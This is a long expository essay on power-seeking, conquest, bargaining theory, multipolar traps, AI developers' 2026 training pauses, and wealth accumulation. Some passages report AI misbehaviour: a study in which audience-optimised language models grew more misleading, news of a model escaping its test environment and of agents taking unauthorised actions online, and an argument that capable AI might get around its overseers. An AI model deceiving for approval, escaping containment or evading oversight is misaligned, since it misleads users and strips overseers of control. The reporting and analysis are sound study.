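Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that power was only weakly linked to states' survival, but that states caught between two rivals were particularly likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the country in between. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795, and a somewhat larger Polish army might only have delayed them.

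The rivals in this account behave much as Mearsheimer would expect. But if survival depends heavily on location, a vulnerable state has less reason to devote all its resources to gaining power. This is weaker evidence against his claims about great powers, because most of the states that died were small.

### Conquest after 1945

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter. She adds that nuclear weapons made great-power war more frightening, and that trade gave countries access to resources without conquest. Some governments obey the norm because they have no territorial ambitions, and others because they fear punishment.

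Counting only the deaths of whole states misses most conquest. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, counted both failed and successful attempts to take all or part of a state. Attempts to take entire countries declined, but attempts to take small areas remained much more common than earlier studies had recognised. Altman's later book covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman: Taking Territory*, 2026).

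Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Now they more often seize a small area and hope to avoid a war. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison, and seizures of such places have not declined. Altman concludes that states are avoiding war more than they are respecting borders. If so, the harm war would do them must explain much of their restraint.

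States that seize a little land at little risk often have motives other than maximising power, although a cautious power-maximiser would do the same. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of the land does little to explain these seizures. States often take territory to be seen taking it, and the plans often come from officers who want to advance their careers. This fits the domestic accounts better than either version of realism, because seizing an empty ridge may greatly improve a colonel's reputation without adding to the country's power.

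Most territorial disputes don't lead to a seizure. Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay (2017) identified 843 territorial claims between states from 1816 to 2001, or about 4.5 new ones a year. Altman's count averages about 1.6 conquest attempts a year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one dispute can produce several attempts.

### What has changed since 2022?

Fazal notes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt to conquer another recognised state outright since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and in September 2022 it claimed to annex four more Ukrainian regions.

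Other recent cases are less clear. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh by force in 2023, but other governments already recognised the region as Azerbaijani. Venezuela has pressed its claim to Essequibo, an oil-rich region controlled by Guyana. In January 2025, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland. A threat suggests that a government thinks it can discuss conquest in public, though a threat is not itself a conquest attempt.

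Even after these events, the conquest of whole states is much rarer than it was in the 19th century. At the old rate, about ten states would have disappeared between 1990 and 2022, even without adjusting for there now being three times as many states. In that time there was one attempt to take a whole country. The claim that conquest has faded is still broadly true of whole states, with one large exception, but it was never true of small seizures.

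RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) argues that other powers may be tempted into wars of conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly with international recognition. Fazal likewise thinks that a limited violation that the world accepts may do more lasting harm to the norm against conquest than a large one it rejects. If so, at least some governments have been refraining from conquest because of the likely consequences.

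### Governments that gave up the bomb

We might expect states that maximise power to want nuclear weapons, which can deter even a much stronger enemy. Ten states have built them, and nine still have them. Estimates of how many others seriously considered it vary, because researchers disagree about whether to count governments that paid for research but never decided to build a bomb. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Argentina and Libya are among those that gave up their efforts.

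South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had completed six when it ended the programme around 1990. Realists can explain the decision by the reduced threat, since the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. Domestic politics could also explain it, because the white government expected to lose power and may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bombs.

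Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their territory. Ukraine had the third largest arsenal in the world, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Keeping the weapons would also have been expensive and brought heavy foreign pressure. In return for giving them up, Ukraine got compensation and, in 1994, promises to respect its borders. Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent.

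Restraint can therefore fit a cost–benefit calculation, as when South Korea stopped under pressure from an ally that protected it. But some of these countries had the money and skills to continue. Their decisions are hard to explain if states want every kind of power they can get, and easier to explain if states want enough security and will accept it from an ally.

### How much do states spend on power?

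World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of global output, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies conflict and weapons. The table shows some countries' military spending as a share of their output. The figures for China, Russia and Ukraine are estimates.

| Country | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% |
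| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Taiwan | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Brazil | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Ukraine's 40% shows how much a government can spend when its survival is at stake. Most states spend a small fraction of that, so they are not maximising their military strength this year.

States could still be maximising power over a longer period, because a growing economy can pay for a bigger army later. Suppose two countries each start with an output of 100. The first spends 2% of its output on the military and grows by 3% a year, while the second spends 12% and so grows by only 2%. After 30 years, their outputs will be 243 and 181. If the first country then raises its military share to 12%, it can spend 29 a year, compared with 22 for the second. But it must first go 30 years with a weaker army, which makes sense only if it expects nobody to attack.

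China could be following such a plan. Its military spending rose by 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but this was only about as fast as its economy grew. If it had spent the same share of its GDP as the United States did in 2025, its budget would have been about $613 billion instead of $336 billion. China could be showing this restraint because its aims are limited or because it is being patient.

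The pattern across countries fits Waltz's version better than the simplest version of Mearsheimer's. Poland more than doubled the share of GDP it spends on its military as Russia became more threatening, while Brazil, which faces no comparable threat, reduced its own. If states bought as much power as they could afford, spending should depend mainly on their means. Rivals can also respond to each other's spending by raising their own, which can trap them in an arms race.

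Some states respond less to threats than Waltz would predict. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Randall Schweller called this underbalancing. His best-known examples are Britain and France, which were slow to oppose Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Schweller argued that a government is less likely to respond effectively when its leaders disagree about the danger, its society is divided, or it fears that the taxes and conscription required would bring it down.

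Schweller's cases show that a threatened state can fail to act like a single agent seeking security, but he chose them for that reason, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. Hindsight also makes past threats look clearer than they were. Taiwan's case avoids this problem because nobody yet knows how its dispute with China will end. Taiwan spent only 2.1% of its output on its military in 2025, despite increasingly complex Chinese drills around the island. However, its government has promised to aim for 5% by 2030.

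### Why should power-seekers ever fight?

War uses up soldiers, money and factories that a power-seeking state could have kept. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that two rational states should therefore be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting, even if both are greedy.

Suppose North and South dispute territory worth 100. North has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. North can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and South can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives North between 50 and 70 is better for both. More generally, if North wins with probability p, and war costs North a and South b as fractions of the territory's value, both prefer to give North any share between

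p − a and p + b,

provided neither side enjoys taking risks. The more destructive the war, the wider the range of deals.

This assumes that each state cares about how much it has, but Mearsheimer's states care about how much they have compared with their rivals. War would give North an expected lead of 50 − 30 = 20, and so would a peaceful split of 60 to 40. Any other split would be worse than war for one of them, so no deal would make both better off. Both could gain from a deal if they also worried about a third state, because war would weaken each of them by 10 relative to it.

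Waltz wrote that war occurs because nothing prevents it. Fearon replied that this does not explain why states fail to reach a deal, and he proposed two main reasons for that failure.

States know things about their own strength and determination that others don't, and have a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. If North and South each think they have a 65% chance of winning, each will demand at least 55, and no split can satisfy both. They could compare their evidence, but each would suspect the other of bluffing. Fazal thinks that Vladimir Putin expected far too little resistance from Ukraine, which is the kind of mistake that can lead a state to underestimate its losses in a war.

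States may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose the territory yields 100 a decade for three decades. If North fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170. But South is growing, and after ten years North's chance of winning will be only 30%. North could then expect just 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so South would have no reason to offer it more for the last two decades. Even if South gave up everything for the first decade, North would get only 100 + 50 = 150, so it attacks now. Both would do better if South promised North 180 in total and kept its word, since South would have 120 left and can expect only 110 from war. But nobody can hold South to that promise.

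Fearon also considered disputes over things that states can't divide, such as the Spanish throne. He found this a less convincing explanation for war, because one side could compensate the other or they could draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that such disputes are also commitment problems. The states could avoid the cost of war by drawing lots, but the loser might then refuse to accept the result.

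Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor. It leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although Fearon thought such cases were very important in practice. A ruler who would gain territory without suffering any of the losses has much less reason to settle. Fighting might maximise his own power while reducing his country's.

### How rational does a state have to be?

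Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in *How States Think* (2023) that states are rational most of the time. They call a state rational if its policy rests on a credible theory of how the world works and emerges from a genuine discussion among its decision-makers. They don't require governments to maximise expected utility, because they think leaders rarely know enough to put useful probabilities on the outcomes of a war.

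They judge the decision by how leaders reached it and ignore how it turned out. This is reasonable up to a point, since a well-made decision can still turn out badly. On their account, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were rational, but the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was not.

Critics say this standard for rationality is too easy to meet. A theory is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its logic is consistent and some evidence supports it. Many competing theories of international relations qualify, so a government could cite a credible theory whether it wanted to attack or wait. Leaders may also choose a policy first and find a credible theory for it afterwards, and the records of their meetings might not show which came first. The book's case studies cannot establish how often states are rational, because Mearsheimer and Rosato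 did not pick them at random. Many are decisions that other scholars had called irrational.

Rationality in this sense is a much weaker requirement than coherence. A government might expand its army on one credible theory, cut it four years later on another, and then expand it again. If ministers discussed each decision properly, the state would count as rational every time, even if no stable set of preferences could explain its policy as a whole.

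## When does competition lead a group to results that no member wants?

A government whose ministers discuss every decision properly can still end up with a policy that none of them likes. For example, two rival states might both prefer to spend less on weapons, but each keeps spending because the other does. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected more than a dozen such cases in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The title refers to a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander thinks that features of a society that everyone hates often persist because people respond to incentives that nobody designed.

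He calls these situations multipolar traps. Competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who do so pull ahead, and the rest have to copy them or drop out. Once everyone has done so, nobody has an advantage any more, and they have all lost something they valued.

In one of his examples, a few rats arrive on an island full of food, where they have time to lounge about and make art. They multiply until the island can't feed any more, and then some die in every generation. A sect that gives up art to look for food loses fewer members than the others, so eventually no rat makes art. Selection can bring about this outcome even if no rat chooses it.

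In another example, people do choose. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including its own, $1 a month. A filter stops a farm's waste but costs $300 a month. If k farms have no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − k. A farmer who removes his filter saves $300 and loses $1 from his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. If all the farmers reason this way, they all earn nothing, although each would earn $700 if they all used filters.

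### The prisoner's dilemma

The lake is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each can shorten his own sentence by confessing, but if both confess, they serve longer than if both keep quiet.

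Suppose the only two pharmacies in a town are deciding whether to open on Sundays. The table shows one owner's weekly profit in hundreds of pounds, and her rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival closes on Sundays | Rival opens on Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| She closes | 40 | 12 |
| She opens | 50 | 25 |

Each owner earns more by opening on Sunday, whether or not the other opens. So both open and make 25 each, when they could have made 40 each and had Sundays off. This can happen even if neither is greedy. An owner who would much rather spend Sundays with her children may still open, because she can't afford to earn only 12 by closing while her rival opens.

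A result that no competitor wants may suit everyone else. People who fall ill on Sundays are better off when both pharmacies open. Shops that keep undercutting each other's prices are also in a prisoner's dilemma, and most governments forbid them to escape it by fixing prices. Whether such competition is bad overall depends on how it affects people outside it as well as the competitors.

### A crowd that seems to want something

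When competition leads a group to a result that no member wants, the group can look as if it is pursuing a goal that none of its members has. Suppose 100 drivers travel home each evening by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 0.6x minutes, where x is the number of drivers using it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so nearly everyone ends up taking it and spends about an hour getting home. If half the drivers took each road, the trip would take 30 minutes on the narrow road and 60 on the wide one. By switching roads each evening, every driver could average 45 minutes.

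The crowd isn't minimising the average journey time, but it is minimising something else:

60(100 − x) + 0.3x(x + 1)

The first term counts 60 minutes for each driver on the wide road. The second adds up 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and so on for the drivers on the narrow road, as if each had joined in turn and met only the traffic already there.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Average journey (minutes) | Hidden total |
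|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 3,765 |
| 99 | 59.4 | 3,030 |
| 100 | 60 | 3,030 |

When a driver switches roads, the hidden total changes by exactly as much as her own journey time does. So every driver who switches to get home sooner reduces the total, and the traffic settles when no driver can reduce it further by switching alone. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that a wide range of congestion problems have a hidden total of this kind.

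An observer who assumed that the crowd wanted to minimise the hidden total would predict the traffic well, even after the roads changed. If roadworks doubled journey times on the narrow road to 1.2x minutes, about half the drivers would move to the wide road, as this assumption predicts. By the behavioural definition, the crowd is closer to a goal-directed agent than a thermostat is, because the crowd adjusts when the effects of its actions change.

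But the crowd doesn't plan. Suppose the council promised to widen the narrow road if 40 drivers kept off it for a month. Someone trying to minimise the hidden total in the long run would send 40 drivers the other way. Each driver, however, would lose time by keeping off the road and would have little effect on the council's decision.

The crowd doesn't defend its supposed goal of keeping the hidden total low either. If the council proposed a toll, drivers might complain about the money, but none would complain that the total was going up. Nor would anyone look for new ways to lower it. A driver might find a shortcut, but only because she wanted to get home sooner. The paperclip maximiser is dangerous largely because it would resist changes that reduced the number of paperclips and look for new ways to make more.

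In some traps, the members have a reason to enforce the rules that harm them. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because he expects the others to enforce it. A blogger who replied to Alexander thought it would collapse, because people would criticise it over dinner with relatives they trusted, and then with friends, until everybody knew that everybody else hated it too. That seems plausible if families can talk in private, but less so if the first person to speak might be talking to an informer.

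### Does it matter who takes part?

Replacing all 100 drivers with strangers would not empty the narrow road. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that many processes similarly tend to reach the same result no matter which people or organisations carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and she catches up. The people in front choose the route, but who is in front may change. Talking the whole group out of going may even be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant.

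Critch, who is mainly concerned with AI, tells several versions of a story in which companies automate more and more of their work until people lose control of the economy. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the order makes little difference because companies that automate less fall behind. He compares competitive pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat's. A company that departs from the trend loses business, which pushes it back towards the trend or out of the market. He declines to call such processes agents because he thinks the term would confuse more than it helped.

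If he is right, persuading or removing one participant will often achieve little. A driver who gives up the narrow road out of public spirit makes room for somebody else. A toll on the narrow road works better because it changes every driver's incentives. If the toll equals the value of 30 minutes of a driver's time, the drivers will divide evenly between the roads, since 0.6 × 50 + 30 = 60. The toll cancels out the benefit of the shorter journey for those who pay it, so the drivers gain only if the council gives the money back. Sharing it equally among all 100 drivers is worth 15 minutes to each, which leaves everybody with the equivalent of a 45-minute journey.

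One critic objected that competition makes companies produce efficiently, but doesn't determine what their owners do with the proceeds. The owners could keep their other values if doing so barely slowed their companies down. This is an important limit on the argument, because competitors have to give up only what slows them down. Critch replied that some safeguards do slow companies down. For example, a board that wanted to check its automated managers' decisions might stop checking them when rival boards stopped.

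### What stops things getting worse?

Most pharmacists still have some free time, and people still make art. Alexander gives four reasons why competition hasn't already destroyed everything it could:

- **Spare resources.** When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, so for a while they needn't compete.
- **Physical limits.** A slave-owner who starved his slaves would get less work out of them.
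- **Competition to please people.** A coffee grower has to sell coffee that customers like and offer wages that workers will accept.
- **Coordination.** People can agree on rules and punish those who break them.

Alexander considers only coordination a good reason for hope. New technology can weaken the first two restraints, for instance by providing workers who never need to sleep. The third protects people only while they have something competitors need and can tell what they are getting in return. If a pesticide raised yields but made customers ill, and the customers couldn't tell, competition would favour the growers who used it.

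### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. An audience of 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between two versions of each message.

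El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the versions that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained them to predict what each audience member had thought of the two versions. The trained models then competed against the original models with new products, candidates and articles, while another AI system checked their messages for falsehoods and other harmful content. The table gives results for the second method, whose models won slightly more often on average than those trained with the first.

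| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had said at least 78. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media. All this happened even though the models were told to stick to the truth. The one clear exception was Llama, which spread less disinformation on social media after training.

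People seem to share the simulated audience's preferences, at least for sales. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's description 520 times (56.2%), very close to its success rate with the simulated customers.

The changes in honesty are smaller than they may seem from the paper's headline figures. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media means about three more false posts in every hundred. For sales and elections, the paper's summary also pairs the gains from one model or training method with the harms from another.

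It is also unclear whether the models won by being dishonest. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to mislead but won barely more than half their contests, so the extra falsehoods brought almost no advantage. Training on messages chosen at random would help show how much of the change came from competition. The audience had no chance to discover that a claim was false, whereas a real customer who found that the watch case wasn't silicone could return it and write a bad review. Honesty might therefore be a better strategy in a market with informed customers than it was in the experiment.

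### Meeting the same rival again

The pharmacists might do better than the table of their profits suggests, because they face the same decision every week. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette used the same payoffs in part of an experiment published in 2011. Students played repeatedly with the same partner. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, and when it ended, they started again with a new partner. In some sessions the chance of another round was 3/4, so a game lasted four rounds on average. In others it was 1/2, for an average of two.

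Suppose a player's partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. In the longer game, she can expect 4 × 40 = 160 if she cooperates, and only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 if she defects throughout. But her partner might always defect. The table shows what she can expect from each kind of partner, assuming that if she starts by cooperating, she stops as soon as he betrays her. The last column treats the two kinds of partner as equally likely.

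| Chance of another round | Her choice | Partner who cooperates until betrayed | Partner who always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Cooperate | 160 | 87 | 123.5 |
| 3/4 | Defect | 125 | 100 | 112.5 |
| 1/2 | Cooperate | 80 | 37 | 58.5 |
| 1/2 | Defect | 75 | 50 | 62.5 |

In both games, two players who trust each other have no reason to defect, but a player who is unsure about her partner should cooperate only in the longer one. The students largely behaved this way. With these payoffs, cooperation became more common with experience in the longer game but remained uncommon in the shorter one. Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed many similar experiments in 2018 and again found that cooperation depends on whether it is worth the risk, not just on whether it is possible.

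This is encouraging for the pharmacists, who expect to be neighbours for years, but less so for the fish farmers. A pharmacist can punish her rival by opening on Sundays, but a farmer who removes his filter to punish one polluter harms the other 998 farms just as much. The students also always knew what their partners had done, whereas a farmer could switch off his filter at night without the others knowing.

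### Rules made by the people who live with them

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she argued that such groups can sometimes avoid ruining what they share without government control or private ownership.

One of her cases was the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers used to fight over the best places. In the 1970s, they agreed on a list of fishing sites, spaced far enough apart that their nets would not interfere with one another. Each September they drew lots for their starting sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day until May, so everyone got a turn at the best sites. The rules were easy to enforce because a fisher who arrived at a good site on his day would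 notice if somebody else was there.

Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource, the users helped make the rules, and someone watched for cheating. Punishments usually started small and grew for repeat offenders. She also described groups that had failed, including other Turkish fisheries where too many competing users couldn't agree on rules. She chose her cases to learn why some groups succeeded and others failed, so they don't show how often groups succeed.

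Alexander could accept all this, since rules with punishments are what he means by coordination. Ostrom's evidence counts more against his suggestion that the surest protection is a single ruler above all competition, because the fishers of Alanya needed neither such a ruler nor the benevolent superintelligent AI he hopes for. Several of Alexander's readers also pointed out that even a dictator has to compete for the loyalty of generals and officials, as Stalin did on his way to power.

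### Can the farmers sign a contract?

The blogger who thought the country of electric shocks would collapse also proposed a way to save the lake. The farmers could sign a contract that requires them to install filters but takes effect only if all 1,000 sign. A court would fine anyone who broke it. A farmer can then expect to earn $700 if he signs and nothing if he refuses, because without his signature the others will go on polluting.

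But the others may not carry out this threat. If one farmer refuses, the other 999 can sign a new contract without him. They would earn $699 each instead of nothing, and he would earn $999. If m farms have filters, each of them earns m − 300 dollars, so any group of more than 300 is better off with filters than if nobody had one. A farmer can be sure that the deal will collapse without him only if it has about 301 members. Members of a group that size would earn $1 each, while the farms outside it would earn $301.

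More generally, the blogger complained that Alexander seems to assume that people are completely selfish and competition is perfect. The blogger thought that even slightly less selfish people could escape most traps. Real people have consciences and reputations. When a group of women in a German prison played a one-off prisoner's dilemma in an experiment, more than half cooperated, a higher share than among students. A farmer who would give up $299 a month to avoid fouling his neighbours' water will keep his filter whatever they do. But once more than 700 farms are polluting, a farm with a filter loses money every month, and he may go out of business.

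The reply also argues that Alexander mixes different problems. He presented Las Vegas casinos as an example of Moloch, but gamblers lose money largely because they misjudge their chances or enjoy the risk. Teaching people about probability might reduce that problem, but it wouldn't help the fish farmers, who already understand their situation.

### A treaty that nearly everyone kept

States can't use the blogger's contract, because no court can reliably fine them. They have still solved at least one problem of this kind. In the 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production has almost ended.

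The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the treaty succeeded partly because it restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Rich countries also paid much of the cost of the change in poorer ones, which removed another reason to stay out. The farmers could restrict trade too. Suppose every farm with a filter refuses to deal with farms that have none, and each refusal costs a polluter $1 a month. Polluting saves $299, so once 300 farms have joined, everyone else does better by joining too. The farmers then no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, and only need enough farms to join at the start.

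The ozone problem was also easier to solve than the lake problem. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country followed, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. Some producers still cheated. After 2012, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after they published their findings. The treaty would have been much harder to enforce if nobody could measure the chemicals in the air.

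### AI developers in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI may be in a multipolar trap as well. Each might want more time to make its systems safe but fear that its rivals would use the time to overtake it. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. It dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

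Both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, nevertheless paused some training that summer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI acted after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment, and that it moved resources to safety work. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic temporarily stopped some trial-and-error training after AI agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet.

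These pauses show that companies can stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that companies will make sacrifices for others' benefit. A company whose model breaks into other people's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, just as a selfish farmer will buy a filter if his own waste is killing his fish.

A delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better test. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial,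 because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead.

Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It could afford this because it had raised $81.3 billion that month by selling shares to the public. Alexander counts such spare resources among the restraints on competition, but the new shareholders may also press the company to release models sooner.

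Anthropic continued with smaller research projects during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time. It delayed partly to prevent theft of the model, which is in its own interest. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, although Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait and that its current models can't create their successors without human help, so Anthropic may also have thought that 14 days was enough for now.

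Amodei argued that only a law could ensure that every company complied. A few hours later, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. A company that asks for limits while continuing to race may sincerely want them, just as a farmer who still pollutes may want a contract that binds everyone. But a company could also ask for rules because it expects them to burden its rivals more, or because it expects no law to pass.

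Ostrom's cases suggest looking at who checks for cheating and what happens to those caught. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine its models and safety practices. An outside examiner makes it harder for a company to claim it has paused when it hasn't, but can't fine a company that stops cooperating. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its decision will be most informative if a rival is about to overtake it then.

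## What does a build-up of wealth or power show about goals?

Competing companies may build up money and equipment even if everyone in them only wants to stay in business, so it is unclear how much the build-up reveals about what they want.

One bold answer is that gathering resources is what makes something an agent. *Consequentialists*, an essay that tries to explain the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of agency, defines an agent as a physical structure that steadily takes in resources. Such a structure needs reflexes that work together and somewhere to store what they bring in.

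The essay describes hypothetical simple animals with randomly chosen reflexes. An animal that puts food in its mouth but also spits out anything in its mouth will starve. Another that eats some food and hides the rest can survive a week when food is scarce. Staying alive uses energy, so over many generations the animals with conflicting reflexes die out. The survivors' reflexes all tend to take in useful things and keep out harmful ones, even if no animal has a goal in mind.

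According to the essay, the world makes some things more useful than others, so a resource isn't simply whatever an agent values. A factory gives its owner influence over much else, while a distinctive style of dancing doesn't. If anything an agent valued counted as a resource, even a rock could have resources. But a rock doesn't respond to money or any other ordinary resource, so anyone can take a $100 bill lying on it.

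This deals with the rock, but it makes "agents gather resources" true by definition. It also seems to misclassify some things. A forgotten savings account stores money and grows every year, but it would do nothing if the bank stopped paying interest. A lottery winner who works less to see more of her children is pursuing a goal while earning less.

The essay also describes an imaginary driving-licence office whose staff bend the rules to get things done. It argues that people so good at managing favours and contacts would also find a way around an incompetent boss, and that a highly capable AI might do the same to its overseers. A commenter replied that a rigid, unhelpful office might still unite against a hostile boss, while a flexible, helpful one might fail to. The essay's writer agreed and said the example was only an illustration.

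The same commenter warned against calling politicians good strategic thinkers just because their actions have large effects that they seem to have steered towards. By that standard, the covid virus would count as a strategic thinker, since it infected billions of people and mutated around vaccines. Another commenter complained that the definition identifies those who succeed in accumulating wealth or power without explaining what kind of thinking, if any, makes them successful.

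### Getting rich by luck

Suppose everyone starts with £100, and each year a coin toss decides whether a person's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Someone with k good years out of 20 ends up with

100 × 1.5ᵏ × 0.6²⁰⁻ᵏ pounds.

Wealth grows by 5% a year on average, so the mean after 20 years is about £265. But a good year and a bad year together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone with ten of each ends up with only £35, which is also the median. About three-quarters of people end up with less than they started with. The luckiest 5.8%, who had at least 14 good years, have £1,362 or more each and are expected to hold about 66% of all the wealth.

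Nobody in this example makes any decisions, so even a fortune that grows every year doesn't prove that its owner had a plan. Among a million people, we should expect about one to have 20 good years in a row by chance and finish with more than £332,000, though a biographer would probably attribute that person's success to a strategy.

In 1931, Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Growth in each period then multiplies the firm's size by a random factor, which adds a random amount to the logarithm of its size. The sum of many independent random amounts tends to follow a bell curve, so firm sizes should approach a lognormal distribution, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve and a few firms are far larger than the rest.

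Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, found a slightly different pattern, in which the chance that a firm is larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size. In a draft of the article, Axtell counted 14,903 American firms with 365 to 1,093 employees in 1997, 4,909 with 1,094 to 3,280, and 1,657 with 3,281 to 9,841. Each time the size triples, the number of firms falls to about a third. Random growth can produce this pattern too, for example if firms can't shrink below some minimum size.

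In *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018) later used more detailed Census data and found that a lognormal distribution fits better than Axtell's power law, even among most groups of large firms. They point out that Axtell's method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, is poor at telling the two distributions apart. Combinations of the two fit best.

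This correction matters a lot to economists who study how trouble at one giant firm affects a whole economy. It matters less here, because simple models of random growth can generate either distribution. We should expect a few enormous companies even if their managers were no more ambitious than those at other companies.

But a distribution that luck could have produced may have another cause. Axtell complained that random-growth models aren't economic explanations, because they contain no economic variables. In *Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2006), he compared one standard random-growth model with real firms and found that the firms' sizes fluctuated quite differently from the model's. To separate luck from any more lasting cause, researchers have to follow the same people or firms over time.

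### Some people earn more year after year

If wealth depended only on coin tosses, someone's returns in one decade would not help predict their returns in the next. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, using tax records for the whole of Norway from 2004 to 2015. Because Norway taxed wealth, the records covered what people owned, including shares in private businesses, as well as what they owed and earned.

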